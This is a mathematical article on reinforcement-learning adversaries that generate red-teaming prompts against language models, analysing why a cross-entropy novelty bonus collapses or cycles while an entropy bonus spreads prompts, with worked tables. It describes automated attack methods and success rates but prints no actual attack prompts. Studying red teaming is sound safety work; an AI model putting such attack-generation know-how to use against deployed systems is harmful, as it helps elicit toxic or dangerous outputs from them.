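# Entropy regularisation and cross-entropy novelty bonuses: why an adversarial prompt generator can collapse to a single prompt

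## An adversary that writes prompts, and two ways to reward variety

Red teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it behave badly, such as by writing an insult, leaking a telephone number or giving dangerous advice. People can write such prompts by hand, but a second language model can write far more of them. Researchers often train this second model, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. They score each prompt by how badly the first model, the target, responds, and adjust the adversary so that high-scoring prompts become more likely.

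Adversaries of this kind tend to settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them. One remedy is a novelty bonus, which rewards prompts that differ from what the adversary produced earlier. Another is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading the current output over many prompts. The formulas for some versions of the two look almost the same, and one theoretical analysis moves from the novelty bonus to the entropy bonus in a single sentence. But under some conditions the novelty bonus drives the adversary to a single prompt, while the entropy bonus keeps its output spread out.

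### Finding failures and training them away

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked this one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) start from this case and argue that human testers alone find too few failures, and too narrow a range of them. They had one language model, the adversary, write test questions for a target model, then ran a classifier over the replies to flag harmful ones. An adversary with no special training wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or about 3.7%. One of the adversaries trained with reinforcement learning drew an offensive reply more than 40%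 of the time.

The same prompts can also be used to train the target. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) alternate between training two models. The adversary learns to write prompts that the target answers badly, and the target, now the defender, learns to answer them better. This is appealing because the training prompts follow the defender's weaknesses as they change, which a fixed collection of prompts can't do.

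Variety matters for both uses. A tester with ten thousand variants of one successful question knows about only one weakness. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal as finding every prompt that elicits an unwanted response, and count each missed region as an untested part of the target. A defender trained against a repetitive adversary practises on only one kind of prompt. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in the peer-reviewed version of their paper that, without a reward for diversity, their adversary kept to "a single pattern", which trained the defender poorly.

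### The training loop

A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For the mathematics, then, the adversary is a probability distribution q over all possible prompts, and anyone who can run the model can compute q(x) for a particular prompt x. Training repeats four steps:

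1. The adversary samples a batch of prompts.
2. The target answers each prompt, once or several times.
3. A classifier scores each answer for the unwanted behaviour.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the adversary's parameters so that prompts with high scores become more probable and prompts with low scores less so.

A round consists of many passes through these steps, and q_t denotes the adversary's distribution after round t. If the defender also trains, each round includes a separate turn for it.

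Step 4 depends on the attack reward a(x). *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the average toxicity score, between 0 and 1, that a classifier gives to the answers the target might produce for x. Zheng and colleagues instead score the quality of the answer and have the adversary minimise it, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.

### Why reward alone gives no reason to spread

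An adversary trained on attack reward alone has a simple objective, the average of a(x) over the prompts it writes:

Σ q(x) · a(x)

An adversary's average attack reward cannot exceed the reward of its best prompt. Suppose prompt A has a reward of 0.9 and prompt B has a reward of 0.8. An adversary that writes each half the time averages 0.85, while one that writes only A averages 0.9. Any probability on B lowers the average, even though B is also a useful find for the tester. The average is therefore highest when all the probability is on A. This distribution is called a point mass, and collapse here means movement towards a point mass or towards a handful of near-identical prompts.

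If A and B both score 0.9, every mixture of the two has the same average, so the objective does not favour keeping both or dropping one. Training rarely keeps both, though, because the algorithm learns from samples. Whichever prompt happens to appear early and score well becomes more probable, so it appears more often in the next batch and gains again. Hong and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which training reinforces a few effective prompts once the adversary has found them and neglects alternatives that would have worked equally well.

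Perez and colleagues foresaw the problem and penalised the adversary for straying from its starting model. The penalty preserved variety but made the attacks less successful. With the strongest penalty they tried, the adversary's questions were about as varied and as difficult as a set written by paid human testers. With the weakest, the adversary reached its success rate of over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. That is some way from a literal point mass, since the wording around the word still varied, but a tester reading the output would have learned roughly one thing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that attack diversity still falls during training with newer algorithms.

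### Entropy, cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Three quantities are enough to state the remedies precisely, and all of them use the negative logarithm of a probability, −log p(x). This measures how surprising prompt x is under the distribution p. It is zero when x is certain and grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero.

The entropy of q is the average surprise of its own prompts:

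H(q) = −Σ q(x) · log q(x)

It is zero for a point mass and largest when q treats all prompts alike.

The cross-entropy of q with respect to p is the average surprise of q's prompts when p supplies the probabilities:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) · log p(x)

It is large when q produces prompts that p makes unlikely.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

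It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. (It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping q and p changes its value.)

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two logarithms gives an identity that connects all three:

KL(q, p) = H(q, p) − H(q)

To see the differences, suppose there are only two prompts, A and B, and that after the previous round the adversary wrote A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Call this distribution p. The surprise of A under p is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, and the surprise of B is −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The table compares four distributions the adversary might have after the next round.

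| New distribution q | Probability of A, B | H(q) | H(q, p) | KL(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Only A | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Only B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

In each row the last column is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, as the identity requires. Entropy and cross-entropy measure different things, although both rise when the adversary moves from the old distribution to an even split. An adversary that writes only B, shown in the bottom row, has the highest cross-entropy in the table but zero entropy, because it differs greatly from its predecessor but has no variety.

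### The two bonuses

The entropy bonus adds the entropy of the current distribution to the objective, with a weight γ that sets how much variety counts against attack reward:

Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q)

The cross-entropy bonus adds the cross-entropy with respect to the previous round's distribution:

Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q, q_{t−1})

Under the entropy bonus, prompt x receives −γ log q(x), where q is the distribution being trained. This bonus shrinks as x becomes more common and reaches zero when the adversary writes only x. Under the cross-entropy bonus, x receives −γ log q_{t−1}(x), which stays fixed for the whole round because the previous distribution no longer changes. In the example, B receives 1.609γ whether the adversary writes it one time in five or every time, so within a single round nothing in the bonus discourages the adversary from writing only B.

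The bonus can also be large. A prompt that the previous adversary would have written one time in a million receives a bonus of 13.8γ, while an attack reward on the scale above never exceeds 1. Zheng and colleagues keep the bonus finite by assuming that every prompt the adversary can produce has at least some minimum probability.

Hong and colleagues reward prompts for differing from past ones because an adversary can be quite random and still draw on the same small stock of effective prompts in every round. Entropy measures that randomness but doesn't take earlier prompts into account. Their objective therefore combines an entropy bonus with a set of novelty rewards, along with a KL penalty that keeps the prompts close to natural language. The novelty rewards compare each new prompt with all earlier ones by the short runs of words they share and by how close their meanings are, as represented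 by a separate model. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a method that trains an attacking and a defending model together, uses the same two comparisons to penalise similarity to a pool of earlier successful prompts. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists work by Beutel and colleagues that also rewards attacks for differing from past ones.

Rewards that compare prompts' wording or meaning are hard to analyse mathematically, because they depend on the whole history of training and on the details of a similarity measure. The cross-entropy bonus is much simpler because it depends only on the previous distribution over prompts. It treats each prompt as a separate label, so two paraphrases count as no more alike than any other two prompts.

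### Where the question comes from

This simplicity is why Zheng and colleagues use it. In the system they train, the diversity reward measures similarity of wording and meaning, much as in the work of Hong and colleagues. For the theory they replace it with the cross-entropy between the adversary's new distribution and its previous one, which they call a proxy for the diversity score, on the grounds that it too encourages prompts unlike those of the last round. (The formula they print for the bonus has the wrong sign: taken literally, it would reward prompts that the previous adversary found likely. Their explanation leaves no doubt that they mean the negative logarithm.)

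The paper then states that an algorithm with this bonus optimises a game in which the adversary's objective contains γ · H(μ), where μ is the adversary's distribution. The bonus uses the cross-entropy with the previous round's distribution, but the objective uses the entropy of the current one. The paper says that this result can be shown, and its appendix says that the bonus "corresponds to" the new objective, but neither derives the objective from the bonus. The 2025 version merges the two quantities a little further, in an appendix on how the theory differs from the implemented system. That appendix describes the theoretical algorithm as using entropy for its diversity reward, although the printed algorithm still uses the logarithm of the previous round's probabilities.

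After stating the new objective, Zheng and colleagues write that without the entropy term, the adversary converges to a one-point distribution on the prompt where the defender's expected quality score is lowest. They call this undesirable in practice, and the 2025 version adds that diversity constraints lead to a more varied distribution. For a fixed target, the claim about convergence follows from the earlier argument about averages, since the best distribution is a point mass when nothing rewards variety. The claim about diversity constraints is harder to accept as stated. It credits the cross-entropy bonus with the effect of an entropy bonus, but the table includes a distribution that the two bonuses score almost as differently as possible.

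The KL identity locates the disagreement. Rearranged, and with the previous round's distribution in place of p, it reads

γ · H(q, q_{t−1}) = γ · H(q) + γ · KL(q, q_{t−1})

The cross-entropy bonus is an entropy bonus plus a reward for moving away from the previous distribution. If the adversary has stopped changing between rounds, the extra term is zero and the two bonuses are equal, so the step that Zheng and colleagues take looks natural. But if the adversary can change abruptly, the extra term can outweigh the entropy, as it does for the adversary that writes only B. In the following round, B is the common prompt and A the rare one, so a bonus for differing from the last round might send the adversary straight back to A.

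Zheng and colleagues' algorithm also includes a KL penalty, weighted by η, intended to keep each round's distribution close to the last. This penalty discourages the same divergence that the cross-entropy bonus rewards. Whether the adversary spreads out, settles on one prompt or switches between a few must therefore depend on how γ compares with η, and possibly on whether the target stays fixed in the meantime.

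## One round of optimisation: a single prompt under the cross-entropy bonus, a spread under the entropy bonus

The difference between the two bonuses is clearest within a single round. If the target doesn't change, no KL penalty applies, and training continues until the adversary reaches the distribution that maximises its objective, a little algebra shows what each bonus rewards. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and repeated rounds add further complications.

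In an example with four prompts, A, B, C and D have attack rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the bonus has weight γ = 0.1. A tester would want to know about A, B and C. D deserves little attention because it rarely draws a bad answer from the target.

### The cross-entropy bonus leads to a single prompt

With the cross-entropy bonus, the adversary's objective is

Σ q(x) · a(x) − γ · Σ q(x) · log q_{t−1}(x) = Σ q(x) · s(x)

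where s(x) = a(x) − γ · log q_{t−1}(x). The score s(x) adds a prompt's bonus to its attack reward. Like the bonus, it stays fixed throughout the round, so the objective is a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the adversary chooses the weights. Such a function is linear in q: moving one percentage point of probability from C to A raises it by the same amount however much has already moved. The highest average puts all the weight on the highest number.

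The distributions over four prompts form a tetrahedron, whose corners are the distributions that put all their probability on one prompt. A linear function on a tetrahedron reaches its maximum at a corner, so the best adversary for the round generates only the prompt with the largest a(x) − γ log q_{t−1}(x).

If the previous distribution was uniform, each of the four prompts had probability 0.25 and gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139. The scores are 1.039, 0.939, 0.839 and 0.339, so all the probability goes to A. The bonus doesn't affect this result because it is the same for every prompt. Zheng and colleagues start their theoretical adversary from this uniform distribution.

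The same simple argument favours a point mass under attack reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this argument for language models in general. They add that better exploration would not help, because even an algorithm that sampled every sequence equally often would reach the same result. The cross-entropy bonus changes which prompt is best, but the argument still holds. Zheng and colleagues prove that the objective is linear for any diversity reward that depends only on the prompt, but they don't apply this result to the cross-entropy bonus because they then switch to the entropy objective.

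If the previous distribution was uniform, the cross-entropy bonus doesn't break ties in attack reward. Such ties are common when a classifier returns only a verdict of harmful or harmless, since thousands of prompts may then have a reward of 1. If the previous distribution was uneven, the bonus does break ties, but all the probability then goes to whichever tied prompt was rarest in the previous round.

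### Rewarding the full divergence makes matters worse

A bonus for the whole KL divergence from the previous distribution might look like a more direct request for something new. By the identity KL(q, p) = H(q, p) − H(q), the objective becomes

Σ q(x) · s(x) − γ · H(q)

The KL bonus adds an entropy penalty to the linear objective. A point mass has no entropy, so it isn't penalised, and the prompt with the highest score is still optimal. Every mixture has a lower value than before. From the uniform start, an adversary that splits its output evenly between A and B has a value of 0.989 under the cross-entropy bonus and 0.919 under the KL bonus.

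The objective is now convex, so it curves upwards like a bowl and is highest at its edge. Every corner, where a single prompt has all the probability, is a local maximum. Moving a small probability ε away from that prompt lowers the objective by roughly γ · ε · log(1/ε) through the entropy term, while the change in scores can raise it by at most a fixed multiple of ε, which is smaller when ε is small enough. Even D, the nearly useless prompt, is a local maximum, so an adversary that already writes D almost all the time gains nothing by small steps away from it.

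Researchers who train agents in games and simulated environments ran into this problem earlier. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) analyses DIAYN, which trains several policies and rewards each for visiting states that distinguish it from the others. The paper shows that this means maximising a convex function of the states a policy visits, and concludes that nothing guarantees that the solutions will be diverse. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022), which searches for new strategies one after another, uses cross-entropy instead of KL divergence because maximising the divergence encourages a policy with little entropy. Switching to cross-entropy removes the penalty on variety but adds no reward for it.

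### The entropy bonus spreads probability over many prompts

With the entropy bonus, the objective is

Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q)

Each prompt contributes −γ · q(x) · log q(x) to the bonus. The slope of this contribution, −γ · (log q(x) + 1), is very steep when q(x) is close to zero and falls as q(x) grows. Adding a little probability to an unused prompt therefore raises the bonus far more than adding the same amount to a common one. The second derivative, −γ/q(x), is negative everywhere, so the objective is strictly concave and has exactly one maximum. That maximum can't be at a corner, where one prompt has all the probability, because moving a small enough amount to an unused prompt would increase the bonus by more than any loss in attack reward.

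To find the highest point, note that at the best distribution a little extra probability must be worth the same on every prompt. Otherwise the adversary could improve by shifting some from one prompt to another. So for some constant λ,

a(x) − γ · log q(x) − γ = λ for every x

Solving for q(x) gives

q*(x) = exp(a(x)/γ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(a(y)/γ) over all prompts y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula is known as the softmax or Gibbs distribution. In the example the exponents are 9, 8, 7 and 2, and the probabilities come to about 0.665 for A, 0.245 for B, 0.090 for C and 0.0006 for D. The average attack reward is 0.857, so the adversary gives up 0.043 compared with writing only A, and in return a tester sees three useful prompts.

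The softmax solution is a standard result. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives a more general version, in which a KL penalty towards a reference model takes the place of the entropy bonus and the solution multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward. A uniform reference turns this into the entropy solution, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over N prompts is log N − H(q). Zheng and colleagues prove the same general formula without calculus. Applied to the entropy bonus, their rearrangement gives

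Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q) = γ · log Z − γ · KL(q, q*)

The divergence is never negative, so q* maximises the objective, and the formula also gives the loss from any other choice. In the example, the maximum is 0.941, while writing only A achieves 0.900.

The softmax gives equal probability to prompts with equal attack reward, regardless of what the adversary wrote before. By contrast, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with a KL penalty towards the starting model converges, equally good options keep the proportions they had at the start. An adversary that began with a nine-to-one preference between two equally effective prompts would still have it at the end.

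### The weight γ as a temperature

The weight γ acts like temperature in physics, where a system moves among many states when hot and settles into the one with the lowest energy when cold. Under the softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two prompts is exp(difference in attack reward / γ). A prompt whose attack reward is 0.1 higher than another's is therefore 2.7 times as likely at γ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at γ = 0.01.

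| Weight γ | A | B | C | D | Average attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.0006 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 0.281 | 0.254 | 0.154 | 0.713 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.650 |

As γ approaches zero, the solution approaches a point mass on the best prompt, or an even split among the best prompts if several tie. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the uniform distribution, whatever the attack rewards are.

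A generator can give every action a probability above zero and still collapse, because some of those probabilities can be far too small to matter. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions while a second model learns to catch them. They add an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. In an appendix, they derive the softmax solution for the penalty, observe that every action keeps some probability, and conclude that the generator cannot collapse. The mathematics is sound, but an adversary with the distribution in the top row would write A about 20,000 times for every B, and any tester would call that collapse. Juneja and colleagues set both weights to 0.01, which together act as a temperature of 0.02. At the optimum for a fixed opponent, if two wrong steps were equally likely at the start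 and differed by 0.1 in expected reward, the one with the higher reward would become about 150 times as likely as the other.

### How the cross-entropy bonus overshoots the entropy solution

The softmax formula also shows which prompt the cross-entropy bonus selects. Taking logarithms gives a(x) = γ · log q*(x) + γ · log Z, and substituting this into the score yields

s(x) = γ · log Z + γ · log( q*(x) / q_{t−1}(x) )

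The first term is the same for all prompts, so the best prompt is the one with the largest ratio of its probability in the entropy solution to its previous probability. An adversary with the cross-entropy bonus generates only that prompt. The next table shows what happens from four different starting points.

| Previous probabilities of A, B, C, D | Scores of A, B, C, D | Best distribution for the round |
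|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.039, 0.939, 0.839, 0.339 | Only A |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.936, 0.961, 0.941, 0.661 | Only B |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.1499, 0.0001 | 0.951, 0.939, 0.890, 1.121 | Only D |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0.0006 | 0.941 for all four | Any distribution |

In the second row, the previous adversary wrote B slightly less often than the entropy solution would, so the cross-entropy bonus makes the new adversary write B every time. The third row is more troubling because the same thing happens with D, the weakest of the four prompts. The entropy solution gives D a probability of 0.0006 and the previous adversary gave it 0.0001, so the bonus puts all the probability on D.

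The bottom row starts from the entropy solution. All the scores are equal there, so every distribution is optimal, including the current one and all four point masses. If sampling noise tilts the distribution slightly before the next round, the scores are no longer tied and one prompt gets all the probability.

This behaviour is typical of a tangent, and the cross-entropy bonus is the tangent, or linear approximation, to the entropy bonus at the previous round's distribution, p. The slope of entropy at p in the direction of prompt x is −log p(x) − 1, and the tangent's value at another distribution q is the cross-entropy H(q, p). This equals the entropy of q when q = p and exceeds it everywhere else by the KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p).

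The tangent links the bonus to the entropy objective, a connection that Zheng and colleagues leave unexplained in their main text. The proof in their appendix bounds changes in the objective by a linear expression that combines the reward with the logarithm of the previous probability, which amounts to using the tangent. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) builds an algorithm for exploring agents on the same idea. The algorithm rewards states according to the slope of the objective at the current mixture of policies, finds a policy that maximises this reward, and gives that policy only a small share of the mixture. The share must be small because a tangent approximates the curve well only near the point where it touches. An adversary that moves all the way to the maximum of the linear objective goes as far from that point as the space of distributions allows.

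### Why novelty in text favours long and meaningless strings

The four-prompt example leaves out a feature of language. Because a prompt's probability is a product over its tokens, its surprise is a sum:

−log q_{t−1}(x) = −Σ log q_{t−1}(token i, given the tokens before it)

No term in this sum is negative, so additional tokens can only increase the total, and unlikely tokens increase it more than likely ones. The cross-entropy bonus therefore rewards length and incoherence, whether or not they help the attack.

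The cross-entropy bonus can exceed the attack reward, which is at most 1. For example, a fluent 20-token prompt with an average surprise of 2 per token has a total surprise of 40, so at γ = 0.1 it earns a bonus of 4. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *TRE*). A string of 100 tokens drawn at random from that vocabulary has an expected total surprise of at least 100 × ln 150,000, or about 1,192, and so an expected bonus of at least 119. An adversary that pursued novelty alone would end on the string its predecessor was least likely to write, which would usually be meaningless and as long as the length limit allows.

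The minimum probability that Zheng and colleagues assume does not remove this incentive. They suggest that a practitioner can satisfy the assumption by setting a minimum token probability during generation. A minimum of 1% excludes the least likely tokens, but a prompt of 100 tokens can still earn a bonus of up to 46. Dividing the surprise by the number of tokens would stop the reward for length but still favour incoherence, because random tokens have a high average surprise.

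An adversary trained on samples is unlikely to reach this optimum in one jump. A string that it would produce once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in a batch, so the string's very large bonus will almost never affect training. The adversary will probably move towards the optimum gradually. Slightly longer prompts and slightly odder words earn a little more reward, so they become more common, which makes even longer and odder prompts easier to sample.

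### Entropy over whole prompts can also favour noise

An entropy bonus has a related weakness because there are so many possible strings. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about e^238 strings of 20 tokens. Suppose e^60 of them are effective attacks with a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The softmax makes each effective prompt e^(1/γ) times as likely as each useless string. At γ = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, but useless strings outnumber effective prompts by a factor of e^178, so almost all the probability would fall on useless strings. For effective prompts to make up at least half of the output, γ would have to be below about 0.0056. A weight that produced a reasonable spread over four prompts is far too high when every string of tokens is an option.

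The same ratio appears in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025), which bounds how far a model's reward can fall short of the best possible when the model has nearly finished training with an entropy bonus. One term in the bound is the bonus weight times the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to optimal ones. This term grows with output length, vocabulary size and the scarcity of optimal outputs. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was. Scarcity should be less of a problem in red teaming than in mathematics, because a target usually answers many prompts badly. But the arithmetic above suggests that even a very large number of effective prompts is small compared with the number of meaningless strings.

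Huang and colleagues describe how the damage builds up from token to token. An entropy bonus raises the probability of each unsuitable token by a tiny amount, but there are so many of these tokens that the total, ε, can be substantial. The chance of writing T tokens without choosing an unsuitable one is (1 − ε)^T. If ε is one in a thousand, a prompt of 32 tokens stays coherent about 97% of the time, while a text of 4,096 tokens does so less than 2% of the time.

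They tested the prediction by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on two kinds of mathematical task with different length limits. Entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy when the limits were short. On competition mathematics, every weight they tried lowered accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points from a baseline of 64.12%, to almost zero. The long-text results probably overstate the danger for an adversary, because a single wrong token does more harm in these tasks than in red teaming and attack prompts are often short. The loss at 32 tokens is harder to discount because it occurred in short text, and researchers have reported incoherent output in later experiments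 with prompt generators.

The weights in such experiments don't translate directly into the theory's γ, because implementations measure entropy in different ways. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) distinguishes next-token entropy from whole-response entropy, and monitors the average entropy per token to reduce the effect of response length. The paper notes that this average generally differs from whole-response entropy when lengths vary. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. For example, a model that writes 10 tokens with an average entropy of 2 has a higher average but a lower total than one that writes 100 tokens with an average of 1, since the totals are 20 and 100.

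Shen responds by computing entropy over only the most likely tokens at each step, as do Huang and colleagues. The bonus then rewards spreading probability among plausible continuations, but not across the rest of the vocabulary. Both report better results than with an ordinary entropy bonus, though on tasks that mostly call for correct answers, where losing unusual wording does little harm. An adversary might need some of that wording to find new weaknesses. A KL penalty towards an ordinary language model is gentler, because it excludes nothing outright. Under the optimal policy, each prompt's probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of the attack reward, so a meaningless string, with its tiny reference probability, needs a very large reward to become common.

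## Many rounds against an unchanging target: settling, cycling and the use of past distributions

Under the cross-entropy bonus, a fully optimised round ends with the adversary writing a single prompt. That prompt is then familiar, and every other prompt earns a large bonus in the next round, so the adversary may switch to another one. To follow the adversary over many rounds, suppose the target never changes and the attack rewards of A, B, C and D stay at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.

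If the adversary wrote only A, the other prompts would have infinite surprise and the next bonus would be undefined, so the example now gives every prompt a probability of at least U = 0.001. "Only A" now means 0.997 for A and 0.001 for each of the others.

### Alternating between two prompts, or staying on one

With γ = 0.1 and no KL penalty, the scores a(x) − γ log q_{t−1}(x) are as follows.

| Previous round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Next round |
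|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.039 | 0.939 | 0.839 | 0.339 | Only A |
| Only A | 0.900 | 1.491 | 1.391 | 0.891 | Only B |
| Only B | 1.591 | 0.800 | 1.391 | 0.891 | Only A |

The adversary alternates between A and B for ever. It never favours C, although C is nearly as good as B, and a larger γ would not change this. After a round on one prompt, the other three each have probability 0.001 and earn the same bonus, so the adversary moves to the one with the highest attack reward, which is B after A and A after B. The bonus depends only on the last round, so a prompt from two rounds ago is rewarded as much for novelty as one the adversary has never favoured.

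With γ = 0.01, the bonus is at most 0.069. After a round on A, B scores 0.869 and A still scores 0.900, so the adversary stays on A permanently.

In general, the adversary stays on the best prompt if its lead in attack reward over the second-best exceeds the bonus that the second-best can earn:

a(best) − a(second) > γ · log(0.997/U) ≈ γ · log(1/U)

For a gap of 0.1 and a floor of 0.001, the change from staying to alternating comes at γ ≈ 0.0145.

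Alternation is much more likely with real prompts, at least in theory. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with the earlier minimum of 1% per token, log(1/U) is about 460, so with the same gap of 0.1 the adversary would stay on one prompt only if γ were below about 0.0002. The gap between the two best prompts is also likely to be tiny when thousands of prompts work about equally well.

### Adding a KL penalty

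With the KL penalty from Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, and leaving the floor aside for the moment, the adversary maximises

Σ q(x) · a(x) − γ · Σ q(x) · log q_{t−1}(x) − η · KL(q, q_{t−1})

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

Σ q(x) · [a(x) + (η − γ) · log q_{t−1}(x)] + η · H(q)

This has the same form as the entropy-bonus objective, with η as the entropy weight and the expression in square brackets as the reward. The penalty therefore contributes the curvature that the cross-entropy bonus lacks, and a single prompt can no longer be the best answer in any round. The softmax formula gives the new distribution:

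q_t(x) ∝ q_{t−1}(x)^(1 − γ/η) · exp(a(x)/η)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one.

When γ = 0, there is no bonus and the exponent on q_{t−1} is 1. Each round multiplies the old probabilities by exp(a(x)/η) and rescales them, so after t rounds from a uniform start, the adversary's distribution is proportional to exp(t · a(x)/η). This is a softmax whose temperature, η/t, falls towards zero. With η = 0.2, A is about 22,000 times as likely as B after 20 rounds. A penalty for leaving the previous round's distribution therefore only slows collapse, because that reference moves with the adversary. A penalty for leaving a fixed reference model would permanently limit how far the adversary moves from that model.

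With the bonus, the exponent is smaller than 1 and the influence of older rounds can fade. If the distribution stops changing, q_t and q_{t−1} are equal, and the formula reduces to

q(x) ∝ exp(a(x)/γ)

This is the entropy solution from the single-round analysis. The KL weight η has dropped out, so it affects whether and how fast the adversary reaches this solution but doesn't change the solution itself.

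### How strong the penalty must be

To see whether the adversary reaches that solution, compare two prompts x and y. At the entropy solution, the logarithm of their probability ratio is (a(x) − a(y))/γ. Let e_t be the amount by which the actual log-ratio differs from this after round t. Taking logarithms of the update gives

e_t = (1 − γ/η) · e_{t−1}

Each round multiplies the error by the same factor, so the error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η > γ/2.

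If η is larger than γ, the factor is positive and the adversary approaches the entropy solution from one side. If η equals γ, the factor is zero and the adversary reaches the solution in one round from any starting point that gives every prompt some probability. If η is between γ/2 and γ, the adversary overshoots, but by less each round. If η is below γ/2, it overshoots by more each round.

The table tracks the four prompts with γ = 0.1 for two values of η, still without a floor. The factor is 0.5 for η = 0.2 and −1.5 for η = 0.04.

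| Round | Probabilities of A, B, C, D with η = 0.2 | Probabilities of A, B, C, D with η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.499, 0.303, 0.184, 0.015 | 0.918, 0.075, 0.006, 0.00000002 |
| 2 | 0.588, 0.278, 0.131, 0.003 | 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.002, 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.628, 0.262, 0.109, 0.001 | 0.987, 0.012, 0.0002, almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.647, 0.253, 0.099, 0.001 | almost 0, almost 0, almost 0, almost 1 |
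| Limit | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090, 0.0006 | none |

In the right-hand column, the adversary swings between the strongest prompt, A, and the weakest, D. After round 1, D is so rare that its bonus of 1.76 outweighs its poor attack reward. The adversary moves to D in round 2, which makes A rare, and it then swings back further than before.

The floor of 0.001 would cap these swings. No bonus could then exceed 0.691, and D could never overtake the better prompts. An adversary that maximises the same objective subject to that floor alternates, from the fifth round onwards, between writing A almost every time and writing B 92% of the time and C 8%. It still cycles, though a little more broadly than it does without any penalty.

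### Why the combination works

The cross-entropy bonus is the tangent to the entropy bonus at the previous distribution. Maximising a tangent minus a KL penalty for moving away from the point of contact is a standard optimisation method known as mirror descent. So the bonus and the penalty together amount to mirror descent on

Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q)

with 1/η as the step size. The cross-entropy bonus alone corresponds to an infinitely long step. The condition η > γ/2 is the usual one for such methods, which overshoot when the step is too long for the curvature of the objective.

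Using the KL identity from earlier, the objective for a round can also be written as

Σ q(x) · a(x) + γ · H(q) − (η − γ) · KL(q, q_{t−1})

When η is at least γ, the last term is either zero or a penalty for moving. The adversary can always avoid the penalty by staying where it is, so no round can lower the entropy-regularised objective. When η is below γ, the term is a net reward for moving, which may outweigh a drop in that objective.

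Against a fixed target, Zheng and colleagues' move from the cross-entropy bonus to the entropy objective is correct for the long-run result only if there is a KL penalty more than half as strong as the bonus.

### How often the previous distribution is refreshed

So far each round has ended at its exact optimum. In practice a round is a series of small gradient steps, and at the first of them the two bonuses are indistinguishable. Write ∇q(x) for the change in the probability of x as the model's parameters change. The gradients of the two bonuses are

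Entropy bonus: −γ · Σ ∇q(x) · log q(x)

Cross-entropy bonus: −γ · Σ ∇q(x) · log q_{t−1}(x)

(Differentiating the entropy also produces the term −γ · Σ ∇q(x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.) At the start of a round, q equals q_{t−1}, so the two expressions are identical. After that, they differ by γ times the gradient of KL(q, q_{t−1}), which grows as the adversary moves away from q_{t−1}.

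The number of steps between refreshes of q_{t−1} therefore matters as much as the choice of bonus. If an implementation takes the log-probabilities from the current model at every step, it is using an entropy bonus, even if the bonus is called cross-entropy. Storing the log-probabilities once and then training for a long time gives a cross-entropy bonus in the full sense.

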